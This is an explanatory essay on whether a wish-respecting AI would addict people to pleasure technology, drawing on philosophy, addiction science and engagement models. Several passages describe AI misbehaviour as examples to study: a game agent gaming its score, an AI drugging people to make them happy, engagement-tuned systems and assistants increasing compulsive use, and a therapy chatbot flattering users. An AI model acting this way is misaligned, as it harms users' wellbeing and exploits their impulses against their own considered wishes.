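# Whether an AI that respects human wishes would addict people to pleasure-maximising technology

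## What counts as a wish, a pleasure and an addiction

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Much of the worry in the field is about systems that misread their instructions or pursue goals nobody gave them. The problem of pleasure-maximising technology could arise even with an AI that reliably does what people want. People go back to whatever gave them pleasure, and a capable AI could make such things much better than anyone makes them today. So it might keep people on more and more engaging technology, up to a machine that produces as much pleasure as a brain can hold. Or it might not, because people do not want to live that way when they think about it.

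An AI told to maximise pleasure is a different and easier case than one that respects wishes. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes thought experiments in which someone gives a powerful AI a simple goal such as "make humans happy", and the AI pumps everyone full of heroin, or finds some other way to make people feel good that leaves out a lot of what makes life worth living. The site classes this as outer misalignment, which roughly means that the AI was given the wrong goal. The people in these thought experiments didn't ask for heroin. An AI that respects wishes would build the pleasure machine only if people wanted it, so whether it would do so depends mostly on what counts as wanting it.

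In January, Maya, an invented user, asks her AI assistant to help her practise the cello in the evenings. Every evening since, at about nine, she has asked it for another hour of video, which it makes on the spot to suit her taste, and she hasn't practised. Both requests are sincere and her own, but she only has time for one of them each evening.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

Maya's stated preference is what she says she wants in an instruction, a survey or a rating. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chooses or keeps doing. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed, calm thought about her life as a whole. What she said she wanted in January conflicts with what she says she wants tonight. Her revealed preference is for videos. Her reflective preference is unknown. Most people will guess that it is for the cello,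 but they could be wrong. She might be an overworked nurse who, after thinking it over, would decide that the cello was a New Year's whim and that the videos are the best part of her day.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws finer distinctions, listing six things that an AI could align with. Maya's assistant would have quite different tasks depending on which one it aligned with.

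| Gabriel's target | What the AI does | Kind of preference | Maya at nine o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Stated | It makes the video she has just asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Stated | It has two sincere intentions to reconcile |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows them to prefer | Revealed | It has the next hour ready before she asks |
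| Informed preferences or desires | What the person would want if rational and informed | Close to reflective | It depends on what she would conclude |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | None | It depends on what makes a life go well |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | None | It depends on whose values count |

Few people defend literal obedience. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, and an AI agent trained to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the intention behind an instruction avoids such failures. It does not help much with Maya, because her assistant understands her perfectly well on both occasions.

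Interests and values are not wishes, so an AI that followed either could refuse Maya her video against every preference she has. Gabriel leans towards values, partly because a moral principle can let a person direct the AI to some extent within fixed limits. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they like unless they harm someone else. That principle seems to leave Maya free to spend her evenings as she likes. Following her interests instead would not settle the matter either. Gabriel thinks an AI aligned with a person's interests would not assist in self-harm, but he also notes that some philosophers take well-being to consist only in subjective experience. If they are right, the pleasure machine might be in everybody's interest.

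Revealed preferences need the most attention because behaviour is the easiest thing for a machine to observe. Gabriel acknowledges that an AI that learns from behaviour can react in real time, without waiting for instructions, and that economists have studied the method for decades. He objects to it on both practical and moral grounds.

In practice, an observer cannot work out a person's motives from behaviour alone. Many different sets of goals would make any given pattern of action sensible, a problem the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Maya may make her nightly request because she prefers video, because she prefers the cello but is worn out by nine, or because the neighbours bang on the wall when she plays. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about how rational Maya is, and the conclusion then depends mostly on that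 assumption. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about choices that people actually face. Gabriel illustrates this with emergencies, but a lifelong pleasure machine is a more relevant example here, since nobody has ever had the chance to accept or decline one.

The moral objections would stand even if an AI could infer motives from behaviour without error. Gabriel gives four reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know of the harm, they may suffer from addiction, they may want to hurt themselves, or they may discount hyperbolically, which means giving so much extra weight to the present that they abandon at night a plan they made in the morning. People also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Preferences adapt to circumstances as well. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people whose lives have held little hope reconcile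 themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate do. Someone who has spent three years alone with made-to-order video may have stopped wanting company, and an AI that went by her choices would conclude that she doesn't need it.

Reflective preferences do not avoid all of these problems. Gabriel defines them as what a person would want if rational and informed, which removes errors that come from ignorance or bad reasoning. But he points out, following David Hume, that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end, including a self-destructive one. Calm thought about one's life as a whole is a more demanding test than Gabriel's, and probably a better one, but its definition does not guarantee that everyone who passes it will refuse the machine. An AI that works from reflective preferences also has to apply a corrective filter to what it observes,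 and someone has to build that filter.

### Liking, wanting and addiction

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that the brain produces pleasure and craving separately, although they usually occur together and people tend to treat them as one thing. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary conscious wishing, because a cue can trigger it without the person having any goal in mind, or even noticing.

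Their evidence came from rats' facial reactions to taste. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet, as a baby does, and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Drugs that block dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, did not suppress the lip-licking, although most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine was the source of pleasure. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank on their own, but they still reacted normally when an experimenter ran a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more keenly without making them like it more.

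This is the basis of the theory of addiction that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993. In some vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-reactive, and it can stay that way for years after they stop. Their liking does not grow along with their wanting. In one ten-year study they cite, people who developed an alcohol disorder reported that their wanting rose while their liking stayed high and level.

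Addiction here means continued use driven by strong wanting, against the person's own reflective preference or despite serious harm to them. This is a working definition, not a medical one. An addiction need not be pleasant. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. In rats, wanting and pleasure can separate even further, so that an animal given certain brain stimulation keeps returning to a rod that shocks it.

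A pleasure need not be addictive. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Opioids are among the strongest chemical pleasures, yet most people who take them do not become addicted, so a very pleasant technology could exist that addicts few or none of its users.

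How far this applies to Maya's videos is less certain than the rat work might suggest. Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs and are defending their own work. They now extend it to some people with compulsive gambling, binge eating or pornography use, whose brains react strongly to the relevant cues, but applying it to made-to-order videos would extend it further. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* takes a more cautious view, treating the split between wanting and liking as a departure from the norm that often results from artificial interference with dopamine. If that is right, Maya may keep asking for videos simply because she enjoys them. A sign of the split would be that she asks as often as ever while telling her friends the videos bore her.

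Some theorists also deny that addiction is compulsive and regard drug use as a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge concede that addicts can sometimes resist and do respond to incentives. But they argue that an addictive urge "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", rather than pushing a person along against their choice as a gale would. If they are right, an AI that relies on revealed preference alone cannot distinguish an addict from someone who is getting what they prefer, because their behaviour looks the same from outside.

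### From the feed to the wire

Pleasure-maximising technology is any device or service designed to give as much pleasure as possible. The most familiar examples are a feed that picks each item to suit one viewer and an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or lover. But a company can measure engagement (time spent, clicks and return visits) much more easily than enjoyment, so a feed tuned for engagement may track wanting more than liking.

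The most extreme pleasure technology exists only in thought experiments and fiction. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain to make them believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. The customer chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside, the customer believes it is all really happening. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and later surveys have tested that expectation. He gave three reasons for refusing. First, people want to write the novel, not just feel as if they are writing it. Second, they care what kind of person they are, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind, witty nor dull. Third, the machine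 confines its users to a reality made by people, with nothing deeper behind it.

Nozick objects to a life out of touch with the world, whether or not the experience machine causes craving. His objection would still apply if users could leave the machine without distress. The machine also provides whatever experience a customer desires, not just pleasure, so a customer could order a hard life with a tragic ending. In a 1989 restatement, Nozick added that he did not object to a temporary visit, and that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses.

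Larry Niven's device is cruder because its pleasure comes from electric current alone, with no novel or friend involved. His 1969 story, whose opening pages appear on AbeBooks' page for *Death by Ecstasy*, begins in 2123 with the discovery of Owen Jennison, dead in an armchair in his small Los Angeles apartment with a month's growth of beard. A cord runs from the wall socket to a black cylinder in the top of his head, which Niven calls a droud, "a current addict's transformer". The room is almost bare, and a detective suggests that Jennison may not have noticed his surroundings. Jennison is a wirehead, and wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. AI researchers also use the word for a separate subject, a system that tampers with its own reward signal.

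Nozick's customer leaves the tank for ten hours every two years. An AI that served reflective preferences could use that time to consult the customer, though two years in the tank would have shaped the person it consulted. Niven's addict never gets such a break. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* contrasts the wire with a third possibility, which is to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to rid human life of suffering without plugging anyone into a machine.

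### What the AI would be doing

"Addict people" can describe very different conduct. An AI might permit a pleasure, as when Maya opens a video service herself and the assistant leaves her alone. It might supply one on request, as her assistant does now. It might recommend one, for example by telling her at five to nine that there is a new episode she would love. Or it might design the product to keep her watching, for example by cutting each hour to end where she will find it hardest to stop.

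Letting Maya use the technology is compatible with almost any idea of respect for wishes, and it would be odd to say that an AI had addicted someone it merely failed to stop. Supplying the technology acts on a preference she has stated. Designing it is harder to justify by anything she has said, since people seldom ask for something they will be unable to stop using. An AI that designed such a product would have to be inferring her wishes from her behaviour or serving someone else, such as a company that earns money for each hour of use.

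The company's choices matter even when its motives are good. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two ways to build an AI that acts for a user. A proxy copies the user's own attitudes, while an off-the-shelf tool works within limits set by its developer. The paper is about attitudes to risk, but the distinction also applies here. As a proxy, Maya's assistant would copy her weakness for one more hour. As a tool, it might stop at two hours a night, and Maya could fairly question the developer's right to set that limit.

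People take four positions on what such an AI would do. The first is that it would addict people, because in practice it would learn their wishes from their behaviour, and people keep choosing what they find hard to stop using. The second is that it would not, because people reject addiction when they reflect on it, often while still addicted (they want not to want the drug), and an AI that respects wishes must respect that one. The third is that engineered pleasure could be good for people, so an AI that supplied a lot of it without the harm and compulsion might be helping them. The fourth is that the question has no fixed answer, because an AI that serves people for years can change what they want and may end up respecting wishes it created.

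## The case that it would: behaviour is taken for wishes

An AI that respects people's wishes has to find out what those wishes are, and the easiest way is to watch what people do. The argument that it would addict them starts there, and it doesn't depend on a greedy company. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how an online platform whose only aim is to make its users happy could still draw them into long sessions that do them no good, because it assumes that people who stay longer must be getting more out of it.

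Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host, wanting to please, refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that somebody will put them out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been safe. A platform is like a host who can engineer the chips, because it picks from an enormous range of content to suit each user. Maya's assistant makes its videos from scratch, so it could tailor them to her even more precisely.

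### Two selves and a stream of videos

The model splits a user into two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. The user gets a stream of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Only when an item fails to appeal to system 1 does system 2 get to decide. Four quantities describe what happens:

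- p is moreishness, the chance that an item makes the user take the next one on impulse.
- q is the span of the user's interest, the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere, per item.

A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. It loses interest with probability 1−q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. Each item is worth v but takes time worth W, which gives a total of (v−W)/(1−q).

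In the second phase system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it and still cost W each, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grab system 1. That may happen at once, with the last item of the first phase, so the second phase lasts p/(1−p) items on average and costs pW/(1−p). Adding the phases together gives:

Expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

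System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee what system 1 will do. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

Suppose Maya could spend the evening playing the cello, which is worth 1 to her per video-length of time, so W=1. A video is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and q is 0.8, so she wants five videos on average. The platform can make her want more videos without making them any better.

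| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, Maya watches twice as many videos as she wanted and ends up no better off than if she had never opened the app. If a platform tracks only the middle column, this row will look like a success. The platform will also settle on it, because the session gets longer as p rises, up to the point where Maya would stop coming.

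### Why session length does not settle it

Kleinberg and colleagues give three examples of what a platform might be doing when engagement rises. In one, it is improving its content. Suppose Maya's videos start with no moreishness, and the platform raises both v and q by 0.1. She now watches ten videos instead of five, and her benefit rises from 5 to 11. In the second example, shown in the table, the platform raises only moreishness. She again goes from five videos to ten, but her benefit falls from 5 to 0. The platform records the same behaviour in both cases.

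The third example is probably the most realistic, because it assumes that moreish content is also more enjoyable. If v is 2+p and the other numbers are unchanged, Maya's benefit rises to about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9 and she is watching between fourteen and fifteen videos. She would lose some of this benefit if everything moreish were banned, but also if session length were used as the guide, because it keeps rising long after her benefit has peaked.

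Engagement is sometimes a good guide to utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. An AI assistant could do the same by stretching an answer over twenty messages, without tempting the user.

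The behavioural record may also be biased towards impulse in a way the platform doesn't detect. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn people's reactive behaviour rather than their reflective behaviour. Maya's ten-video evenings fit this. When p is 5/6, five out of six of her decisions about whether to go on are impulsive, and those decisions make up most of the data the platform learns from.

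None of this depends on who owns the system. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser plug-in that works only for the user and re-ranks a feed based on the user's activity. It too would have to put the most engaging items first, because it would have only behaviour to go on. Maya could pay for her assistant herself, see no advertising and still get the ten videos.

The model also explains why people suddenly quit. Once p goes even slightly above 5/6, Maya can expect to lose by opening the app, so she stops using it. The platform sees her sessions lengthen from five videos to six, nine and ten before they stop. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

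In the basic model, the option to quit limits the harm, because someone who can foresee a bad evening will stay away and so never expects to come out worse than zero. That protection fails when the content arrives unasked, as when a friend's message has a video embedded in it. With p at 0.9, opening the app would lead Maya to watch fourteen videos and lose 4, so she would never open it. But if her assistant already had the first video playing when she sat down, she would lose the 4 anyway. An always-present assistant is therefore more worrying than a website with the same content.

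Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness is not addiction. In their model, watching videos last night doesn't make tonight's harder to resist. To capture that effect, a model has to let past use change the value of the next use, and the best-known theory that does so leads to the opposite conclusion about whether behaviour can be trusted as a guide to what people want.

### The rational addict

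*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. It applies this theory to addictions to alcohol and cocaine, and also to work, television, music, religion and other people.

In Becker and Murphy's model, what people get from consuming something today depends partly on a stock left behind by past consumption. Each use adds to the stock, and a fixed share of it fades each period. If Maya watches an hour of video a night and a tenth of her stock fades each day, the stock levels off at ten hours. In a harmful addiction, a bigger stock makes the next hour more attractive but lowers her well-being or her earnings, so the same hour leaves her less satisfied than it once did. In a beneficial addiction, the stock does her good. Jogging is one of their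 examples, and playing the cello might be another.

A rational person takes all this into account, including both the money an hour of video costs and the harm that the added stock will do later. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more in future. That happens when a growing stock raises the appeal of the next hour by more than it raises that hour's combined expense and later harm. This is more likely for people who care little about the future, and for goods whose after-effects fade quickly.

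When the effect is strong, there can be a tipping point. A person's consumption dwindles to nothing if it is below that point, and climbs to a high level and stays there if it is above. A temporary shock can therefore hook someone permanently. Becker and Murphy's examples are peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam. One bad month at work in February might have hooked Maya. The theory also predicts that strong addictions end only by going "cold turkey", because each cut in consumption makes the next hour less appealing and the habit ends quickly. So sudden quitting, which looked like good evidence for the two-selves model, also fits this one.

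One objection is that addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that many people become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a death or a divorce, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. This is the best argument for an AI that keeps supplying what people choose. If Maya is lonely and the videos get her through the evening, an assistant that withheld them for her own good would be taking away what helps her. But the theory also implies that an AI could addict people and still be respecting their wishes.

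The evidence that addicts think ahead is fairly good. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that by 1975 the American Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, and related health information, had reduced cigarette consumption per head by 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the harm to them was decades away. People acting purely on impulse would not have responded like that. But people who think ahead can still fail to do what they planned.

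### Smokers who plan to quit

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, accept that smokers look ahead, and they give better evidence for it than earlier studies did. Those studies tested whether people smoked less this year if prices were going to rise next year. But of 160 changes in American state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, only 8 became law a year or more before they took effect, so most smokers could not have known what was coming. Gruber and Köszegi instead used birth records that showed how much mothers smoked, and found that the women cut down after a state passed a tax rise but before it took effect.

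They then dropped the assumption that people stick to their plans. In their model a person values the present and the future as:

U(now) + β[δU(next period) + δ²U(the period after) + …]

Here U is the utility of each period, δ is the ordinary discount on each further period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything that is not happening now. When β is 1, this describes Becker and Murphy's consistent planner. Suppose β is 0.7, which is at the low end of what Gruber and Köszegi consider reasonable over a week, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. An evening of video is worth 10 to Maya, and missing her practice means a loss of 12 later. In January both lie in the future, so she compares 7 with 8.4 and plans to practise. At nine o'clock nothing else has changed, but the video is immediate and the loss is still in the future, so she compares 10 with 8.4 and asks for the video.

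Smokers do seem to behave like this. Gruber and Köszegi report that eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, that the average smoker tried about once every eight and a half months, and that 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent expected not to be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of those had quit by then. Some smokers also deliberately make smoking worse for themselves. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A consistent planner would have no reason to do that, since people who can rely on themselves not to smoke gain nothing by making smoking more expensive.

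This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Gruber and Köszegi admit that failed attempts to quit could come from people still learning how hard quitting is, although they doubt that anyone learns so slowly. Their data were too imprecise to distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's, because both predict that smokers will cut down before a price rise. Piccoli and Tiezzi likewise criticise the wider literature because evidence that people look ahead does not show that their preferences are consistent over time.

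Which model is right still matters a great deal. If smokers are consistent planners, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to others. If they are not, it should also count the harm that smokers do to themselves against their own plans. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at about $30 a pack, or a hundred times the harm to others. An AI faces the same choice with Maya. It should keep making the videos if she is a consistent planner and help her to stop if she is not, though her viewing history might be identical in both cases.

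Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, criticise revealed preference in another way, arguing that addicts' use is often a mistake, triggered by cues that past use has taught the brain to react to, and that addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it. Their less technical account, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), describes a fast, unreflective brain mechanism that learns to forecast how pleasant something will be. Addictive drugs act on that mechanism directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. Slower reasoning can sometimes override the forecast but can't correct it.

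In the resulting model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode they choose what they prefer, which may well be the drug, and in the hot mode they take the drug whatever they prefer. More past use and more exposure to cues make the hot mode likelier. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel insist that this is one person with one set of preferences, who sometimes acts on a bad forecast, rather than two selves with different preferences. Their view avoids the question of why system 2 should count as the real Maya, but an AI would still have to work out which of her choices came from which mode. It would also need to avoid becoming a cue itself, as it might if it chimed at nine every evening.

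Like Robinson and Berridge's theory, this one fits drugs better than videos. Bernheim and Rangel note that researchers disagree about whether television and internet use can be clinically addictive. They think that when something doesn't act directly on the forecasting mechanism, the forecast roughly matches the pleasure that follows, so asking for another wonderful video would not be a mistake. Direct brain stimulation could make the forecast wrong, because a wire could act on the mechanism at least as directly as a drug does.

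### Teaching the system, or telling it

In the two-selves model, Maya can only stay or leave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends that model by letting users train the algorithm. System 2 decides whether to accept each item, and system 1 decides how long the user then spends on it. The algorithm maximises engagement. It can offer a tempting item, which holds every user for longer, or a rewarding one, which would be better for some users. Those users can refuse tempting items until the algorithm learns what they are like, but they lose whatever each refused item would have given them.

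When enough other users are happy with the tempting items, refusing them pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Shirali derives the condition:

1/(1−γ) > r(b)/(r(b)−r(a))

The rewarding item is worth r(b) to the user and the tempting one r(a), and γ is the weight she gives the next item relative to the present one. The left-hand side is roughly how many items ahead she is planning. If the rewarding item is worth 10 and the tempting one 5, she needs to plan more than two items ahead. If the tempting one is worth 8, she needs to plan more than five ahead, and if it is worth 9, more than ten. Temptations are therefore hardest to train away when they are worth nearly as much as the rewarding item. A user who doesn't plan far enough ahead accepts every tempting item, and the algorithm keeps offering them.

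Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes this easier. Suppose the tempting item is worth 8 to the user and holds her twice as long as the rewarding one, and the effort of clicking subtracts 1. With the click, she needs to plan three and a half items ahead instead of five.

These results come from a model, not from measurements of real users. Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, but Maya may have no clear idea what the cello is worth to her. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to her case, a therapy chatbot that mostly affirms what users say may keep them talking for longer while delaying their progress. A personal assistant that learned only from Maya would be easier for her to steer than a feed, because other people's habits wouldn't influence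 what it showed her. But she would still have to turn down some videos at the time of day when she finds that hardest.

The two-selves model also treats tastes as fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. Many real systems are built on the same assumption, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) argues that it often fails because recommendations change the preferences the algorithm is meant to learn. Adding something like Becker and Murphy's stock to the model would probably worsen Maya's outlook, since each evening of video could make the next harder to resist. The AI would also have helped create the wish it was serving, which is a separate problem.

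For an AI assistant, the basic model's more important omission is that the platform can't ask users what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss several ways it could find out. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with what they do. In the last row of Maya's table, she would say five videos and watch ten. The platform could also insert breaks and watch what happens. If one item in ten were a pause that had no value or moreishness and didn't change her interest, her ten-item evening would shrink to about 8.6 items and her benefit would rise from 0 to about 1.4. If more and more users add break reminders to their own feeds as the platform tunes for engagement, the tuning is probably hurting them.

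An AI that lets people choose from a menu may still not learn what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a screen of suggestions, any of which may attract system 1 before system 2 has compared them. If each suggestion has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 83 per cent. If Maya picked the video from such a screen herself, her choice would still be weak evidence of how she wanted to spend the evening.

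Platforms rely on behaviour partly because surveys produce much less data. An assistant that talks with Maya every day could ask her whether she wants the videos or the cello, though training an AI on its users' approval has its own problems. The assistant would then have to decide whether her answer at nine in the evening should count as much as her answer at breakfast.

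## The case that it would not: on reflection people reject addiction

Most people would trust the answer Maya gives at breakfast, when she is rested, no video is playing, and she can think about a whole month of evenings rather than the next hour. An AI that served reflective preferences would follow answers like that one. Few people who think calmly about their lives want to be addicted to anything, so the AI would have no reason to addict them, and doing so would go against the preferences it serves.

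This argument is partly true by definition. If addiction means using something against one's own reflective preference, an AI that follows that preference will not knowingly keep anyone addicted. How much very pleasant technology people would still want after thinking about it is an open question, because a person might hate the idea of compulsion and still want six hours of bliss a day.

### Wanting not to want

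In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a paper on free will that used drug addicts as examples and distinguished first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is for a thing, such as a drug or a video, and a second-order desire is about another desire. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wishes about which of one's desires should lead to action.

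Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the second desire to win, but his craving is too strong. The wanton may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of the argument, explains that the willing addict is happy to want the drug and would do whatever it took to get his craving back if it ever faded.

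An AI that went by behaviour would supply all three addicts. One that served reflective preferences would help the unwilling addict to stop, and would have to work out what the wanton would think if he considered the matter. But it would supply the willing addict if he was still content after thinking calmly about his life as a whole. So the claim can only be that few people would want an AI to addict them. Gruber and Köszegi's figures give this some support, since most of the smokers in them wanted to quit, though some of the rest may be willing addicts.

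A second-order desire isn't always reflective. Maya might wish she didn't enjoy the videos only because her sister sneers at them, and the wish might disappear once she noticed where it came from. An AI that automatically followed people's wishes about their own desires would act on wishes that come from guilt and snobbery as well as those that come from better judgement.

### Parfit's daily injection

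A craving is often much stronger than the wish to be rid of it, so an AI that weighed desires by their strength would satisfy the craving. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, invented a case to show what is wrong with weighing desires this way.

Someone tells you that he is about to make your life go better, and injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it in time. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

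Parfit calls a theory of well-being summative if it adds up a person's fulfilled desires and subtracts the unfulfilled ones, weighting each by its strength. Suppose the morning desire for the drug has a strength of 9, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 and goes unfulfilled every day. You gain 7 a day, or more than 2,500 a year, so the theory counts the injection as a great benefit. It would count a drug that caused a stronger craving as better still. An AI that maximised fulfilled desires could do very well by giving people intense desires that are easy to meet.

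Parfit finds this conclusion implausible because you gain nothing from the arrangement. He shows that the theory cannot be repaired by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state, but would also prefer not to have that desire, because if they didn't mind the state it wouldn't be painful. Under the repaired theory their desire would not count, so great pain could not be bad for them. An AI that followed this rule would ignore requests for painkillers from people in great pain.

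His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. Your desires each morning don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed the global preference. The same is true of Maya's answer at breakfast if she already knows how much she will want a video at nine.

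In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood doubts that the case makes sense. The person in it badly wants the injection, knows they are getting it and still wants it while it happens, yet feels no pleasure. But on Parfit's own theory, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The injection would therefore be pleasant, and it is hard to see how it would differ from a morning coffee that you crave and always get. Heathwood adds that the case isn't really one of addiction, which by a standard textbook definition involves distress or harm, and that the word "addiction" probably biases our judgement.

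Robinson and Berridge's review describes cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't feel, which suggests that people can want something without getting pleasure from it. This only partly answers Heathwood, because he thinks pleasure goes with desire in just one sense of the word, and the urge those users felt may not be desire in that sense.

The remaining difference from coffee is that you want not to be addicted. Heathwood asks why this weaker desire should outweigh a stronger one that you satisfy daily. He compares the weaker desire to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can leave. It would be best to lose the aversion, and second best to enjoy the pleasure despite it. This is a good reply when satisfying the craving requires no sacrifice, as Parfit stipulates. It doesn't apply to Maya, whose videos take up the evenings she would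 need for the cello.

Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. This morning's injection is a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so the desire for it might count as global. The same goes for tonight's hour of video. A programmer would need a definition of the term rather than the examples a philosopher can rely on.

Parfit's other argument against adding up desires compares fifty superb years with an endless life barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. Adding up desires favours the second life if it is long enough. Parfit thinks the first is better and that he would prefer it whichever life he had. Heathwood replies by moving from the first life to the second in small steps. A life twice as long and 95 per cent as good at each moment seems better than the original, and so does each further step compared with the one before. Yet after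 ninety doublings, quality would be below 1 per cent of its starting level. Whoever is right about the endless life, an AI that asked people's permission for one small change at a time might lead them to a life they would have refused at the start.

### What a better-informed person would want

People can be wrong about the facts even when they think about their lives as a whole. Informed-desire theories correct for this by basing a person's good on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Parfit quotes an early version from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, on which a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and could imagine them adequately. According to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995), these theories are attractive because a person's good still depends on her own motivations, even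 if the circumstances are idealised.

Sidgwick rejected this account because an informed person could still want the wrong things, as Gabriel also notes. Parfit gives John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes that the man knows he could make great progress in mathematics instead. Someone equally well informed might prefer the wire, and an informed-desire theory would then have to say that the wire was best for him.

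*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to build an AI's goals on such a theory. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

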